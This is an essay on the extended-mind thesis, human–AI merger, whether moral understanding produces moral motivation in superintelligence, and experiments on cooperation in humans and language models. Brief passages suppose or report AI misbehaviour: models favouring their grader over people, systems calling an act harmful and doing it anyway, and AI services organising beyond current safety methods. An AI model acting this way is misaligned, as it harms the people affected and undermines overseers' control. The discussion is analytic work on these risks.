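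Someone might object that Otto could lose his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga could lose her memory through surgery or drink, and that she doesn't stop believing things when she falls asleep. What matters is that the information is there when the person needs it. They list four features that make Otto's case convincing:

- **Constancy:** he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
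- **Easy access:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement:** he believes what he finds there without checking it.
- **Past endorsement:** the information is there because he consciously accepted it earlier.

They are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, since a person might acquire a belief subliminally. They also say the internet would probably fail several of the criteria for most people.

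### Phones and AI assistants

A phone's contact list does well on this test. Its owner consults it before almost every call, opens it in seconds, dials the number without wondering whether it is right, and originally typed the number in. A news feed on the same phone is just as constant and easy to reach, but a company chose what is in it, and the owner may doubt much of it. It therefore makes more sense to judge each use of a phone separately than to ask whether the phone as a whole extends the mind.

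An AI assistant may be constant for a programmer who brings it every problem, but not for someone who asks it for a recipe once a month. Access is easy only while the provider keeps the service running. The provider can also change the model overnight, whereas nobody else rewrites Otto's notebook. The assistant meets the past endorsement criterion least well, because it composes answers that the user has never seen, although notes that it stores at the user's request could qualify.

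Because the test counts automatic endorsement, a user who accepts every answer from an AI assistant has a more extended mind than one who checks them. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, whereas language models have often been confident and wrong. They identify unthinking acceptance as the main way that teams of people and AI fail. A sensible user therefore checks the answers, which makes the assistant "consulted, not extended". Their evidence of overconfidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, and a more reliable assistant would deserve more trust. But the test measures how closely a tool is tied to someone's thinking, so even a dishonest tool can do well if its user trusts it enough.

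Margondai and colleagues prefer José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's idea of an "AI extender", which doesn't require automatic endorsement. The idea comes with warnings that people may lose the skill they have extended, become dependent on the tool, or be manipulated through it. Other philosophers have loosened the test by no longer requiring a tool to do what a brain could do. As *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains, these "second wave" theorists also count tools that complement the brain, provided the thinking would not be the same without them. An assistant meets this standard much more easily. The same paper applies the idea to people whose chatbots have joined in their delusions, since an assistant can be part of a person's delusional thinking as well as their reasoning.

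In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". On this view, a person using an AI assistant is doing what people have always done with pens, maps and language. But not every hybrid is good for the person in it, and according to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that ensure the thinking people hand over to AI improves their own minds and doesn't degrade them. A student who asks an assistant to find holes in her essay, then rewrites it herself, may become a better writer, but she probably won't if the assistant writes it for her.

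Clark does not count every link between a thinking system and an outside store as an extension. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) connected an OpenAI model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words. When someone asked a question, a program found the passages closest to it in meaning and inserted them into the model's prompt. They concluded that the model was not an extended system, even though this process looks rather like Otto consulting his notebook. They were asking whether a machine's thinking extended into a database, so their answer doesn't settle whether a person's thinking can extend into a machine.

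### Coupled to a mind or part of it?

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, among the main critics of the extended mind since 2001, object that something can be coupled to a process without being part of it. A kettle depends on a power station, for example, but the power station isn't part of the kettle. Critics can accept the description of how Otto uses his notebook and still say that his mind stops at his skin. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes this rival view, embedded cognition, which holds that thinking relies on its surroundings but that they aren't literally part of the mind.

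The best reply is that the argument depends on what the notebook does, not just on Otto's connection to it. The notebook's contents would be memories if they were inside Otto's head, whereas the power station's turbines still wouldn't be boiling water for tea if they were inside the kettle. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) makes a similar case for AI. Suppose an assistant and its user adapt to and influence each other, and the assistant does the same job as one of the user's mental processes. A critic must then either name something specific that the pair still lacks or reject functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the job it does.

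Critics say that ink marks mean "53rd Street" only because people agree to read them that way, whereas a memory has meaning without a reader. Defenders answer that some parts of a mind could get their meaning from convention, as long as other parts have meaning of their own. The dispute is unresolved, and the practical stakes may not depend on its outcome. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if an AI system only supports a person's reasoning from outside, anyone who disrupts it must justify doing so in proportion to what they cut off. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

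Otto owns his notebook, though, while a company usually owns the assistant. The assistant might also be more like another person than like a notebook. Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why part of one person's mind couldn't be in someone else's head. They mention John Wooden, a basketball coach who could rarely remember a name, and his wife Nell, who remembered them for him. Even if some of his memory was in her head, she was still a separate person who could have kept a name from him. An AI could likewise hold part of someone's mind and have different aims from theirs.

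A mixed system doesn't have to centre on the human either. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that the organism remains the core of extended thinking and is "currently the most active element". It then proposes the reverse, in which a machine's thinking extends into people, much as in the automated systems that Licklider declined to call symbiotic. The philosopher Susan Schneider argued in her Petrus Hispanus Lectures (2024) that many people are becoming nodes in a "global brain network". She regards this merger as a new control problem, because AI services from different companies might organize themselves into larger systems that current safety methods can't handle.

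*Instrumental succession* puts the case for merger more strongly, calling it "a present reality". It argues that language models are made out of human thought, use human concepts and reflect human values, so it is inaccurate to describe them as potentially hostile aliens. This is a fair point about where models come from, but it doesn't show that they and humans are one system. A forged signature is copied from a real one, yet the forger and the victim are still separate parties. The article also warns that a few powerful people and organizations are setting the terms of the merger, often without enough deliberation.

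### Could people and AI become one organism?

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in 2025 that humans and AI could merge into a larger individual, so that natural selection acted on the combination. They compared this to earlier mergers in the history of life, in which things that used to reproduce separately became parts of a larger individual. Genes joined into chromosomes, and single cells joined into bodies. Complex cells, the kind that make up every animal and plant, began when two microbes merged. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces the opening of Rainey and Hochberg's article, which contains this argument.

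*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes early signs that humans and AI are combining into one system. AI already influences whom people meet as partners and which jobs they get. People train AI, AI changes how people behave, and people increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. In a future combination, people might supply energy and reproduction while AI handled information. Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since in many past mergers the parts lost some autonomy but formed more stable forms of life.

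Dependence doesn't make a new individual by itself, however. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey sets out what else it would take. The combined human–AI units would have to differ from one another, reproduce as units, and pass their differences on to their offspring. He considers three ways this might come about:

| How AI develops | How people and AI would be linked | Would this make a new evolving individual? |
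|---|---|---|
| AI as lasting infrastructure | Developers keep updating AI systems, which affect how people live and who has children | No, because the combination has no offspring |
| AI that reproduces | AI systems copy themselves with variations and form partnerships with people | It could, if the two lineages came to reproduce together |
| AI that children inherit | Each child receives an AI system derived from the parents' | It could, and Rainey thinks this is the clearest candidate |

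Today's language models broadly fit the infrastructure description. Rainey allows a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only together with particular AI systems, but even then the combination would not reproduce. If AI systems evolved separately, their interests might diverge from people's, and both sides would need ways to punish or avoid bad partners. Inherited AI could be technically simple. Rainey (2023) writes in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that the machines' side of reproduction needs only a transfer of algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's.

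A made-up example shows why inheritance matters. Suppose half of all families have an assistant that suits them unusually well, and they raise 2.2 children on average while other families raise 2. If every child starts again with the same standard assistant, the difference in family size has no effect on the next generation's assistants. If children get copies of their parents' assistant, the share of well-suited pairs rises from 50% to about 52% in one generation and to about 72% in ten. Ten generations take roughly 250 years, and few people expect an AI system to stay the same for that long.

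Only variation, one of the three conditions, is clearly present, since people use different systems in different ways. Parents hand down phones and subscriptions and sometimes set up a child's device from their own data, and Rainey counts both as elements of inheritance. But no society reliably gives children an assistant that carries over what their parents' assistant learned, and human–AI pairs do not reproduce as units. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's paper does not predict such a merger.

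This might happen sooner with companies than with families. Firms compete, but they don't normally reproduce. Rainey suggests that if a firm stored its routines, training methods and decision rules in an AI system, someone could copy that system into a new setting, where it would recruit staff and build a similar firm. Competition would then favour the combinations of people and AI that spread best, and this wouldn't have to take a human generation. He expects such firms to tend to choose, train and keep the people who complied with the AI's routines.

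### Four kinds of inseparability

People who say that humans and machines are inextricably linked may therefore be making any of four claims:

| Meaning | What it requires | Familiar example | Humans and AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causally dependent | One would work badly or fail without the other | A city and its power station | True, to a varying degree |
| Part of one mind | The tool does the job of a mental process | Otto and his notebook, on Clark and Chalmers's view | Disputed, and more plausible for some uses than others |
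| Physically joined | The device is attached to the body or inside it | A patient and a pacemaker | True of a small number of people |
| One evolutionary unit | The combination varies, reproduces and passes on its traits | The microbes that became the complex cell | Not true yet |

Evidence for one of these is poor evidence for the others. A pacemaker is inside its owner's body but does none of the owner's thinking. Otto's notebook may be part of his mind even when it is lying on a table. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even a human–AI combination with some properties of an evolutionary individual would need further organization to be a single thinker. Someone who can't get through a working day without an assistant has shown only that they depend on it.

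None of the four shows whose interests the whole serves. A city that depends on one power station may have to pay whatever its owner charges. A tapeworm is physically joined to its host but can harm it. If someone secretly edited Otto's notebook, he would walk wherever they wanted while feeling that he was following his own memory. When two microbes combined to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. He also describes cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils that began as an animal's own cells and now spread between animals. Although a tumour starts as part of its host, we can still ask what it will do to the host.

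The philosopher Rachael Brown and the biologist Robert Brooks make a similar argument about smartphones. As ANU's *Smartphones* (2025) reports, they compare phones to parasites because some apps serve their makers and advertisers "more faithfully than their human users". In ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, Brown emphasizes the benefits of phones, especially for people with disabilities. She does not want people to throw their phones away, but suggests that they ask themselves "who is benefitting here?" In nature, she says, a host can restore a fair relationship only if it can detect exploitation and respond to it. Phone users often can't see the exploitation, and they rely on their phones for so much of their memory and navigation that putting them down is difficult. She thinks legal limits on what apps may do would probably work better than individual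 willpower.

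## Does understanding what is right make an agent do it?

If every machine that understood ethics also acted on it, people would have less reason to worry about depending on one. Many of those who fear superintelligence accept that it would understand ethics, perhaps better than any person does, but doubt that it would care. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether understanding what is right leads an agent to do it. More recently, economists and psychologists have checked whether people who are more intelligent, or who study ethics for a living, behave any better.

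### Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon

Müller and Cannon challenged their opponents to say where a superintelligence's thinking about its goals would stop. It might be unable to reflect on them, be able to but not do so, reflect on them but never change them, or change them but fail to act on the new ones. Häggström rules out the first possibility because a superintelligence can, by definition, do any thinking that people can. He rules out the last because a machine's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. He doesn't know how often a machine would reflect on its final goals, and thinks this may depend on its design. But he expects it would almost never change them, because it would judge any replacement by the goals it already had.

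The exceptions he allows involve bargaining, not ethics. In one, a stronger machine captures a paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will destroy every paperclip it finds if the paperclip maker refuses, and will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The paperclip maker changes its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips. People could make such a threat only to a machine they could overpower.

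Müller and Cannon also complained that their opponents let a Go-playing machine think of robbing a bank but never of keeping a promise. Häggström answers that a machine able to consider an idea may not be able to conclude that it is true. An intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence makes this harder to believe. If "better" means "wins more games of Go" to the machine, then keeping a promise that doesn't affect the game is not better, and an intelligent machine won't believe that it is.

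This reply assumes that "better" means nothing apart from the machine's own goal, which moral realists deny. So Häggström also considers meanings that don't depend on the machine. Suppose "wrong" means "against the Ten Commandments". The machine could work out that killing everyone is wrong in that sense and do it anyway, because its goal concerns Go, not the Commandments. Understanding morality would stop it only if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn, and if learning them compelled the agent to obey rather than just giving it some motive to. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

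The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip-making machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that a machine that changed its goal for this reason had never had the goal of maximizing paperclips. Its real goal had been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. By that reasoning, no machine could count as giving up a final goal on moral grounds, whatever it did. Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which the Tall Order would make impossible.

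He doubts that the Tall Order is true but doesn't dismiss it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is true and that the true morality protects people, and a 10% chance of catastrophe otherwise. The overall risk is then 80% of 10%, or 8%. To bring the risk close to zero this way, someone would have to be nearly certain of a disputed philosophical position.

If machines do revise their goals, they might all end up with the same one, as the Tall Order implies, or they might settle on almost any goal, as the orthogonality thesis suggests. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a possibility between these extremes, in which machines settle on one of a limited number of goals depending on where they started, much as rain falling on different sides of a ridge ends up in different rivers. Developers would then not need to give a machine perfect goals, but they would need to know which starting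 goals lead to a good final one.

### The amoralist

Dung makes two replies to the optimists. The first is that an agent can be skilled at moral reasoning without being motivated to act on it. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning, so its defenders can accept that a superintelligence would write the best ethics papers in the world while denying that it would have to want to act on its conclusions.

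This answers Müller and Cannon better than it answers Railton, who hypothesized that responding to harm and unfairness is part of how an agent becomes intelligent. If he is right, the motive might come with the ability. Dung says that anyone who wants to refute the orthogonality thesis has to show something like this, that an agent can't learn certain abilities unless it has certain goals. He sees little sign of it in present AI, since developers can train a system to excel at maximizing almost any reward. But he leaves open whether training with just any reward could produce the abilities needed for a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

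Dung's second reply concerns moral internalism, which ties sincere moral judgement to motive. The standard objection to it is the amoralist, a person who understands morality but doesn't care about it. An example is a professor of ethics who gives students excellent advice about honesty, publishes subtle papers on lying, and feels no reluctance to lie. Externalists, who deny that moral judgement has to bring a motive, say the professor judges lying to be wrong and is unmoved. Strong internalists say the professor isn't really making a moral judgement. On one version of their view, the professor uses "wrong" to mean only "what other people call wrong".

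Both sides can agree on everything the professor says and does but disagree about what to call it. Internalism is a claim about when someone counts as making a sincere moral judgement, so it doesn't predict that intelligent agents will behave well. If a superintelligence announced that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that the announcement was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting."

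The unmoved professor isn't missing a fact that someone could look up or work out. This counts against the optimist's reply that an unmoved machine must lack some moral knowledge, which a superintelligence would have. If the definition of "superintelligence" includes being moved by morality, then an unmoved machine isn't a superintelligence, but people still have to worry about equally powerful machines that don't meet the definition.

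The weaker, conditional kind of internalism covers only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. This restriction is reasonable, because a severely depressed man may know that he ought to ring his sister and feel no motivation to do it. But a condition about normal human psychology doesn't apply to machines, and a condition about rationality covers them only if being rational includes being moved by morality, which is the original point of dispute. Internalists were a minority of the metaethics specialists in the survey Dung cites, and some of them probably hold only this weaker view.

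An agent may not need feelings to be moral. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) distinguishes moral intention from moral motivation and points out that someone can intend to keep a promise out of duty while having little desire to do so. An AI might similarly intend to act morally without any feelings. That removes one reason for thinking that machines could never be moral, but it doesn't explain why a machine would form the intention.

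### Do people revise their final goals?

People seem to change what they want for its own sake by thinking, which Dung and Häggström say a machine wouldn't do. For example, a banker who has lived for money may decide at fifty that it was never worth having, and spend the rest of her life running a hospice. If thinking can change a person's goals in this way, perhaps it can change a machine's too.

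Dung suggests that people's final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't very convincing, because it would make the banker's love of her children a means to satisfying those drives, and hunger strikers show that people can act against a drive even if they can't get rid of it. Häggström says instead that people change their goals because they are confused about what they want, and a machine need not be confused. He says the closest human equivalent to the paperclip maker's dedication is a heroin addict who robs his own mother to pay for the next dose. But unlike the paperclip maker, many addicts wish they didn't want the drug.

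That difference suggests a better explanation. People want several things at once, and they can use one to criticize another. The banker already cared about being useful or being loved, and she saw what she had given up for her work, so she didn't need to invent new values. A machine with a single goal has no other goal to judge it against.

Dung's other reply is that training may fix a system's final goals independently of its reasoning, which he thinks is plausible for systems trained by reinforcement learning but is less sure about for others. Language models learn from text as well as from rewards, and Tice and colleagues found that models with identical post-training still behaved differently depending on the text they had been trained on beforehand. Real machines like these may have competing tendencies rather than a single goal, and reflection might change which one prevails. But if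 a model's concern for people were much weaker than its concern for its grader, it might resolve the conflict in the grader's favour.

### Intelligence and generosity in Sweden

Nearly every Swedish man born between 1951 and 1979 took an intelligence test at 18 or 19, when he enlisted for military service. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) matched the scores of more than 1.2 million of these men with later official records. These showed whether a man had made a gift of at least 200 kronor (about $20) to a major charity between 2012 and 2015, had voted in the 2009 European election, and had lived in a household that owned a car that could run on electricity, ethanol or another alternative fuel.

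The table gives the increase in the likelihood of each for a man who scored one standard deviation higher, or about 15 IQ points.

| | All men | Twin brothers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | 11% |
| Having an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

The second column comes from 5,890 pairs of twins. Twin brothers usually share parents, schools and friends, so a difference between them is unlikely to come from their upbringing, though the comparison removes only some of the genetic differences. The link is weaker in the second column than in the first, so family background accounts for a good deal of it, especially with voting. The remaining link is still substantial. If one twin had an 18% chance of giving to charity, his more intelligent brother's chance would be about 23%, and differences in income and education explained little of this gap.

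Elinder and Erixson don't claim that these acts are purely unselfish. A man might buy an electric car to save on fuel, or vote for a party that wants to make other people's lives worse. To measure motives more directly, they also asked 581 men how altruistic they were. Men who scored one standard deviation higher on the intelligence test rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic. The link is real but weak, and leaves about 98% of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

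Not every sample shows a link. In *Is IQ related to charitable behavior?*, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) asked 662 people how much they had given to charity in the past year and how many hours they had recently volunteered. IQ had a correlation of 0.01 with giving and −0.06 with volunteering, both close to zero. They relied on people's own estimates, and they acknowledge that most research does find a link. The Swedish evidence deserves more weight because its sample is far larger and it doesn't depend on memory.

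Laboratory results are more mixed. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give another. Elinder and Erixson list experiments with this and similar games in which more intelligent people gave more, others in which they gave less, and a few that found no difference. In *Social preferences and cognitive reflection*, players who gave reflective answers on a thinking test were more selfish in the standard dictator game than players who answered impulsively. These experiments were small and involved small sums, but the dictator's position resembles that of a very powerful machine in one important way, because the other player can do nothing about the decision.

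### Cooperating with someone who can hit back

Intelligence has a clearer effect when the other player can retaliate. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave students a visual pattern-completion test. Higher and lower scorers then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money in separate sessions, without being told why. Each player earned 48 points a round if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another.

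The two groups at first cooperated at about the same rate. Over the session, the higher scorers' rate rose to between 80% and 90%, while the lower scorers' rate stayed at about 40%.

Higher scorers seem to have cooperated more because they were better at sticking to a plan, not because they were kinder. When Proto and colleagues asked the players afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the groups' answers did not differ significantly. Lower scorers were more likely to defect straight after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points and usually lost them far more later. The gap largely disappeared in games without that temptation, such as the stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating and neither can gain by deserting the other. Both groups quickly learned to cooperate in that game and kept doing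 so.

Higher scorers also stopped cooperating so readily when it became less rewarding. With only a 50% chance of another round, both groups mostly cooperated little, apart from one unusual session. Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose your partner will either cooperate until you defect, or always defect. With a 75% chance of continuing, you can expect four rounds together, and these are your total points:

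| Your plan | Partner cooperates until you defect | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until your partner defects | 192 | 87 |
| Always defect | 125 | 100 |

Cooperating gains you 67 points with the first kind of partner and loses you 13 with the second, so it is worth trying if you think there is more than about a 16% chance that your partner is the first kind. If the game has a 50% chance of continuing after each round, you can expect only two rounds. The possible gain falls to 21 points while the possible loss is still 13, so that chance must be above about 38%.

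Proto and colleagues conclude that more intelligent people "are not unconditional cooperators". They were better at seeing and following a policy that paid. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism, raised cooperation, but the effect faded. In other sessions, people with higher and lower intelligence scores played together without knowing each other's scores. Cooperation rose in both groups, and their earnings had converged by the end, so the higher scorers don't seem to have gained at the others' expense.

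### When players know who is more able

Players cooperated less once they could see the difference between their own test score and their partner's. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) had 100 people play the same prisoner's dilemma. In some sessions, the screen showed each player their own score and a narrow range that contained their partner's.

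Players who could see that they had the higher score were less willing to start by cooperating. Their estimated probability of doing so fell by about 12.5 percentage points, a smaller change than the fall of almost 80% in their odds suggests. The effect was stronger when the gap in scores was wider. The less able partners earned about 2.3 points less in the opening round, and the abler players gained nothing significant from their suspicion. The less able players may have trusted their partners more over the rest of the game, but the evidence is mixed.

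Lambrecht and colleagues also tried a game in which both players want to agree but each prefers a different agreement, like a couple who want to spend the evening together but can't settle on a film. When the player who gave way would still do fairly well, abler players who knew they were abler insisted on their own preference more often, and pairs reached agreement less often. When the player who gave way would do much worse, the abler players gave way more. Lambrecht and colleagues suspect that the abler players expected more resistance in that case. If so, they gave way because their partners could refuse, and would not have done so for partners who couldn't.

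### Does thinking it over make people selfish?

In all these games, a clever player might cooperate out of self-interest. Cooperation that can't benefit the player is a better test of whether thinking makes people kinder. One theory predicts that thinking makes them less cooperative. According to this theory, people learn to cooperate by habit because in daily life others remember how we treat them, and stopping to think lets people notice when nobody will remember.

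*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* combined 67 studies, with 17,647 participants, in which experimenters encouraged people either to use their intuition, for instance by hurrying them, or to think carefully. When people had no prospect of reward for cooperating, cooperation was 17.3% more common among those encouraged to use intuition than among those encouraged to think carefully. When cooperating could benefit them, the two groups did not differ significantly.

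That result has not held up well. A later analysis of 82 experiments found that intuition raised cooperation by about 2 percentage points, but this depended on six experiments that told people to rely on emotion over reason. Without those six, the difference was about 1 point and could have been due to chance. Rand (2019) returned to the question with 91 experiments in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, and has argued that poor experimental designs may explain many of the failures to find an effect. Even if he is wrong and the effect is close to zero, that does not support the optimists, because their view requires deliberation to make people less selfish.

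### Do ethicists behave better?

A superintelligence that excelled at moral reasoning would have something in common with a professional ethicist. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) brings together two philosophers' attempts to find out whether ethicists behave better than other academics. They checked how often ethics books went missing from university libraries, who slammed doors during conference talks, who paid the conference fee, who answered emails that appeared to come from students, and how long it had been since professors last spoke to their mothers.

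Across 17 such measures, ethicists broke the supposed norm in 20.8% of observations and other philosophers in 21.1%. The estimate of the difference is precise enough to rule out a large overall gap on these measures. Some of the measures are debatable tests of character, and all were chosen partly because they were easy to count. Schwitzgebel and Rust accept that ethicists might be gentler with their children, or quicker to resist a tyrant, in ways the data don't capture.

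Ethicists do hold stricter views. The contrast was sharpest on eating the meat of mammals:

| | Rated eating it regularly as morally bad | Ate it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other fields | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating the meat of mammals, but only modestly less likely to have eaten it the night before. However, 27% of ethicists said they ate no such meat in a typical week, compared with 14% of professors outside philosophy, so their views may have had some effect. Surveys of professors in German-speaking countries and China have also mostly found little difference in behaviour, and vegetarianism is again the most likely exception.

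But moral argument can change what people do. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a video, and discussed it all in a 50-minute class. UC Riverside (2020) reports that 43% of the meat group then agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Campus dining hall receipts showed that the meat group then bought less meat, while the charity group's rate of meat purchases stayed at 52%. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) again reported a fall in meat purchases.

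This is the best human evidence for the optimists, because the students changed their behaviour and not just their answers. But most of them presumably disliked cruelty to animals before the class began. The argument may have worked by connecting their lunch to that concern, in which case it would not work on a machine that had no such concern.

### From people to machines

The same problem affects the Swedish results. Nearly all men, whatever their test scores, have some capacity for pity, shame and affection, which evolution gave them and their families encouraged. Intelligence may help them act on those feelings, for example by making it easier to imagine what a donation will do for a stranger on another continent. That would produce the pattern Elinder and Erixson found even if intelligence created no concern for others. Intelligence would also help people who wanted to do harm.

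The cooperation experiments depend on the players being roughly equal in power. Each player in Proto's game lost when cooperation broke down, but a machine that could do as well without people would lose nothing. The experiment with disclosed scores is also discouraging, because a gap between two people's scores on a pattern test was enough to reduce trust, and the gap between people and a superintelligence would be far larger and impossible to hide.

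Language models are a partial exception, because they learned from human writing and may have picked up something that works like human concern. If they have, greater intelligence might make that concern more effective, as it perhaps does in Sweden. It would also make them better at pursuing any other aims they had picked up, including pleasing their graders. Some AI systems have already called an act harmful when asked about it and done it anyway, much as an amoralist would. Their answers to moral questions are therefore not enough to predict how they will behave.

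## Do more capable AI systems behave better?

Researchers have also compared how models act when they can cooperate or cheat. If greater intelligence improved a machine's values, more capable models should cooperate more and cheat less. Some do, but models of similar ability often behave very differently. A stronger model also usually differs from a weaker one in other ways, such as how much safety training it has had.

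### Twenty-five models and 38 games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 language models from seven developers on games that economists use to study people. Ten of the 38 games test cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Others involve auctions, bargaining or matching a partner's choice. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the payoffs, the full history of play and the total number of rounds. The options were labelled with random letters so that a model could not pick one for its cooperative-sounding name.

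The models competed in much the same way, with competitiveness scores ranging only from 0.28 to 0.38. In the cooperation games, however, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas, according to an analysis that Affonso cites. Affonso suggests that the models learned strategy from much the same text, while each company's post-training shaped how they cooperate.

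| Model | All rounds | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so a player gains nothing by cooperating in it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and never in the tenth, as one would expect of a player that cooperates because it benefits from doing so. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in more than half of its last rounds, and it mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning. It may value cooperation for its own sake. But Affonso can't rule out that it didn't realize it could defect in the last round without retaliation, in which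 case a more capable version might defect.

### Company, generation and size

Affonso found that a model's developer was a better guide to its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. This is a pattern observed in the 25 models, not the result of a formal test. Models from the same company also differed widely. OpenAI's eight models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, a much wider gap than the 27 points between the average Anthropic and OpenAI models.

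As OpenAI and Google made their models more capable, cooperation sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% to 29% to 57% over three generations. Neither trend holds across the company's full range of models. Among OpenAI's larger models, the rate fell from 54% for GPT-4.1 to 23% for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48% for GPT-5.4. Among Google's Pro models, it fell from 56% for Gemini 3 Pro to 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

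Comparing models by size gives the optimistic view more support. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger Sonnet and Opus models about 70%. Within OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, the rate rose from 15% for Nano to 39% for Mini and 54% for the full model.

Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design. The nine most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, such as copying whatever the other player did last, and played each one once per game. The smaller models also played one another, including some that almost always defect. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6 was responding to a cooperative move in 72% of rounds after the first, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 50%. If Haiku had faced Opus's mix of moves but responded to each type of move as it actually did, it would have cooperated in about 51% of those rounds instead of 37%, compared with 68%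 for Opus. This calculation is rough because some opponents were reacting to the model, but it suggests that a real difference remains.

Small changes to a game can also alter the results. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, and multiplied every payoff by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory this changes nothing, just as pricing a coffee in pence instead of pounds doesn't change what it costs. But cooperation shifted substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, and the language of the prompt also affected it. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more after reading "You are selfish" than after reading "You are cooperative". A difference of a few points between two models in Affonso's games is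 therefore weak evidence of either model's character.

### When helping costs nothing

A model may defect in the prisoner's dilemma only because its goal is to win the game. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) rules out that explanation. In its game, ten copies of a model work on tasks that each need four pieces of information, from a stock of 100 spread among the group. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy and loses nothing, and every agent is instructed to cooperate and maximize the whole group's revenue. A simple program that requests the pieces it needs, sends the pieces others request and submits finished work completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

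OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, and the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. A low score could mean that the agents wouldn't share, or that they failed to ask for what they needed and hand in their work. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues had a program take over one side of the exchange. The program either made all the requests, leaving the agents to decide whether to answer them, or answered all the requests, so that the agents only had to ask and hand in work.

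| Model | Ordinary game | Program asks, agents share | Program shares, agents ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

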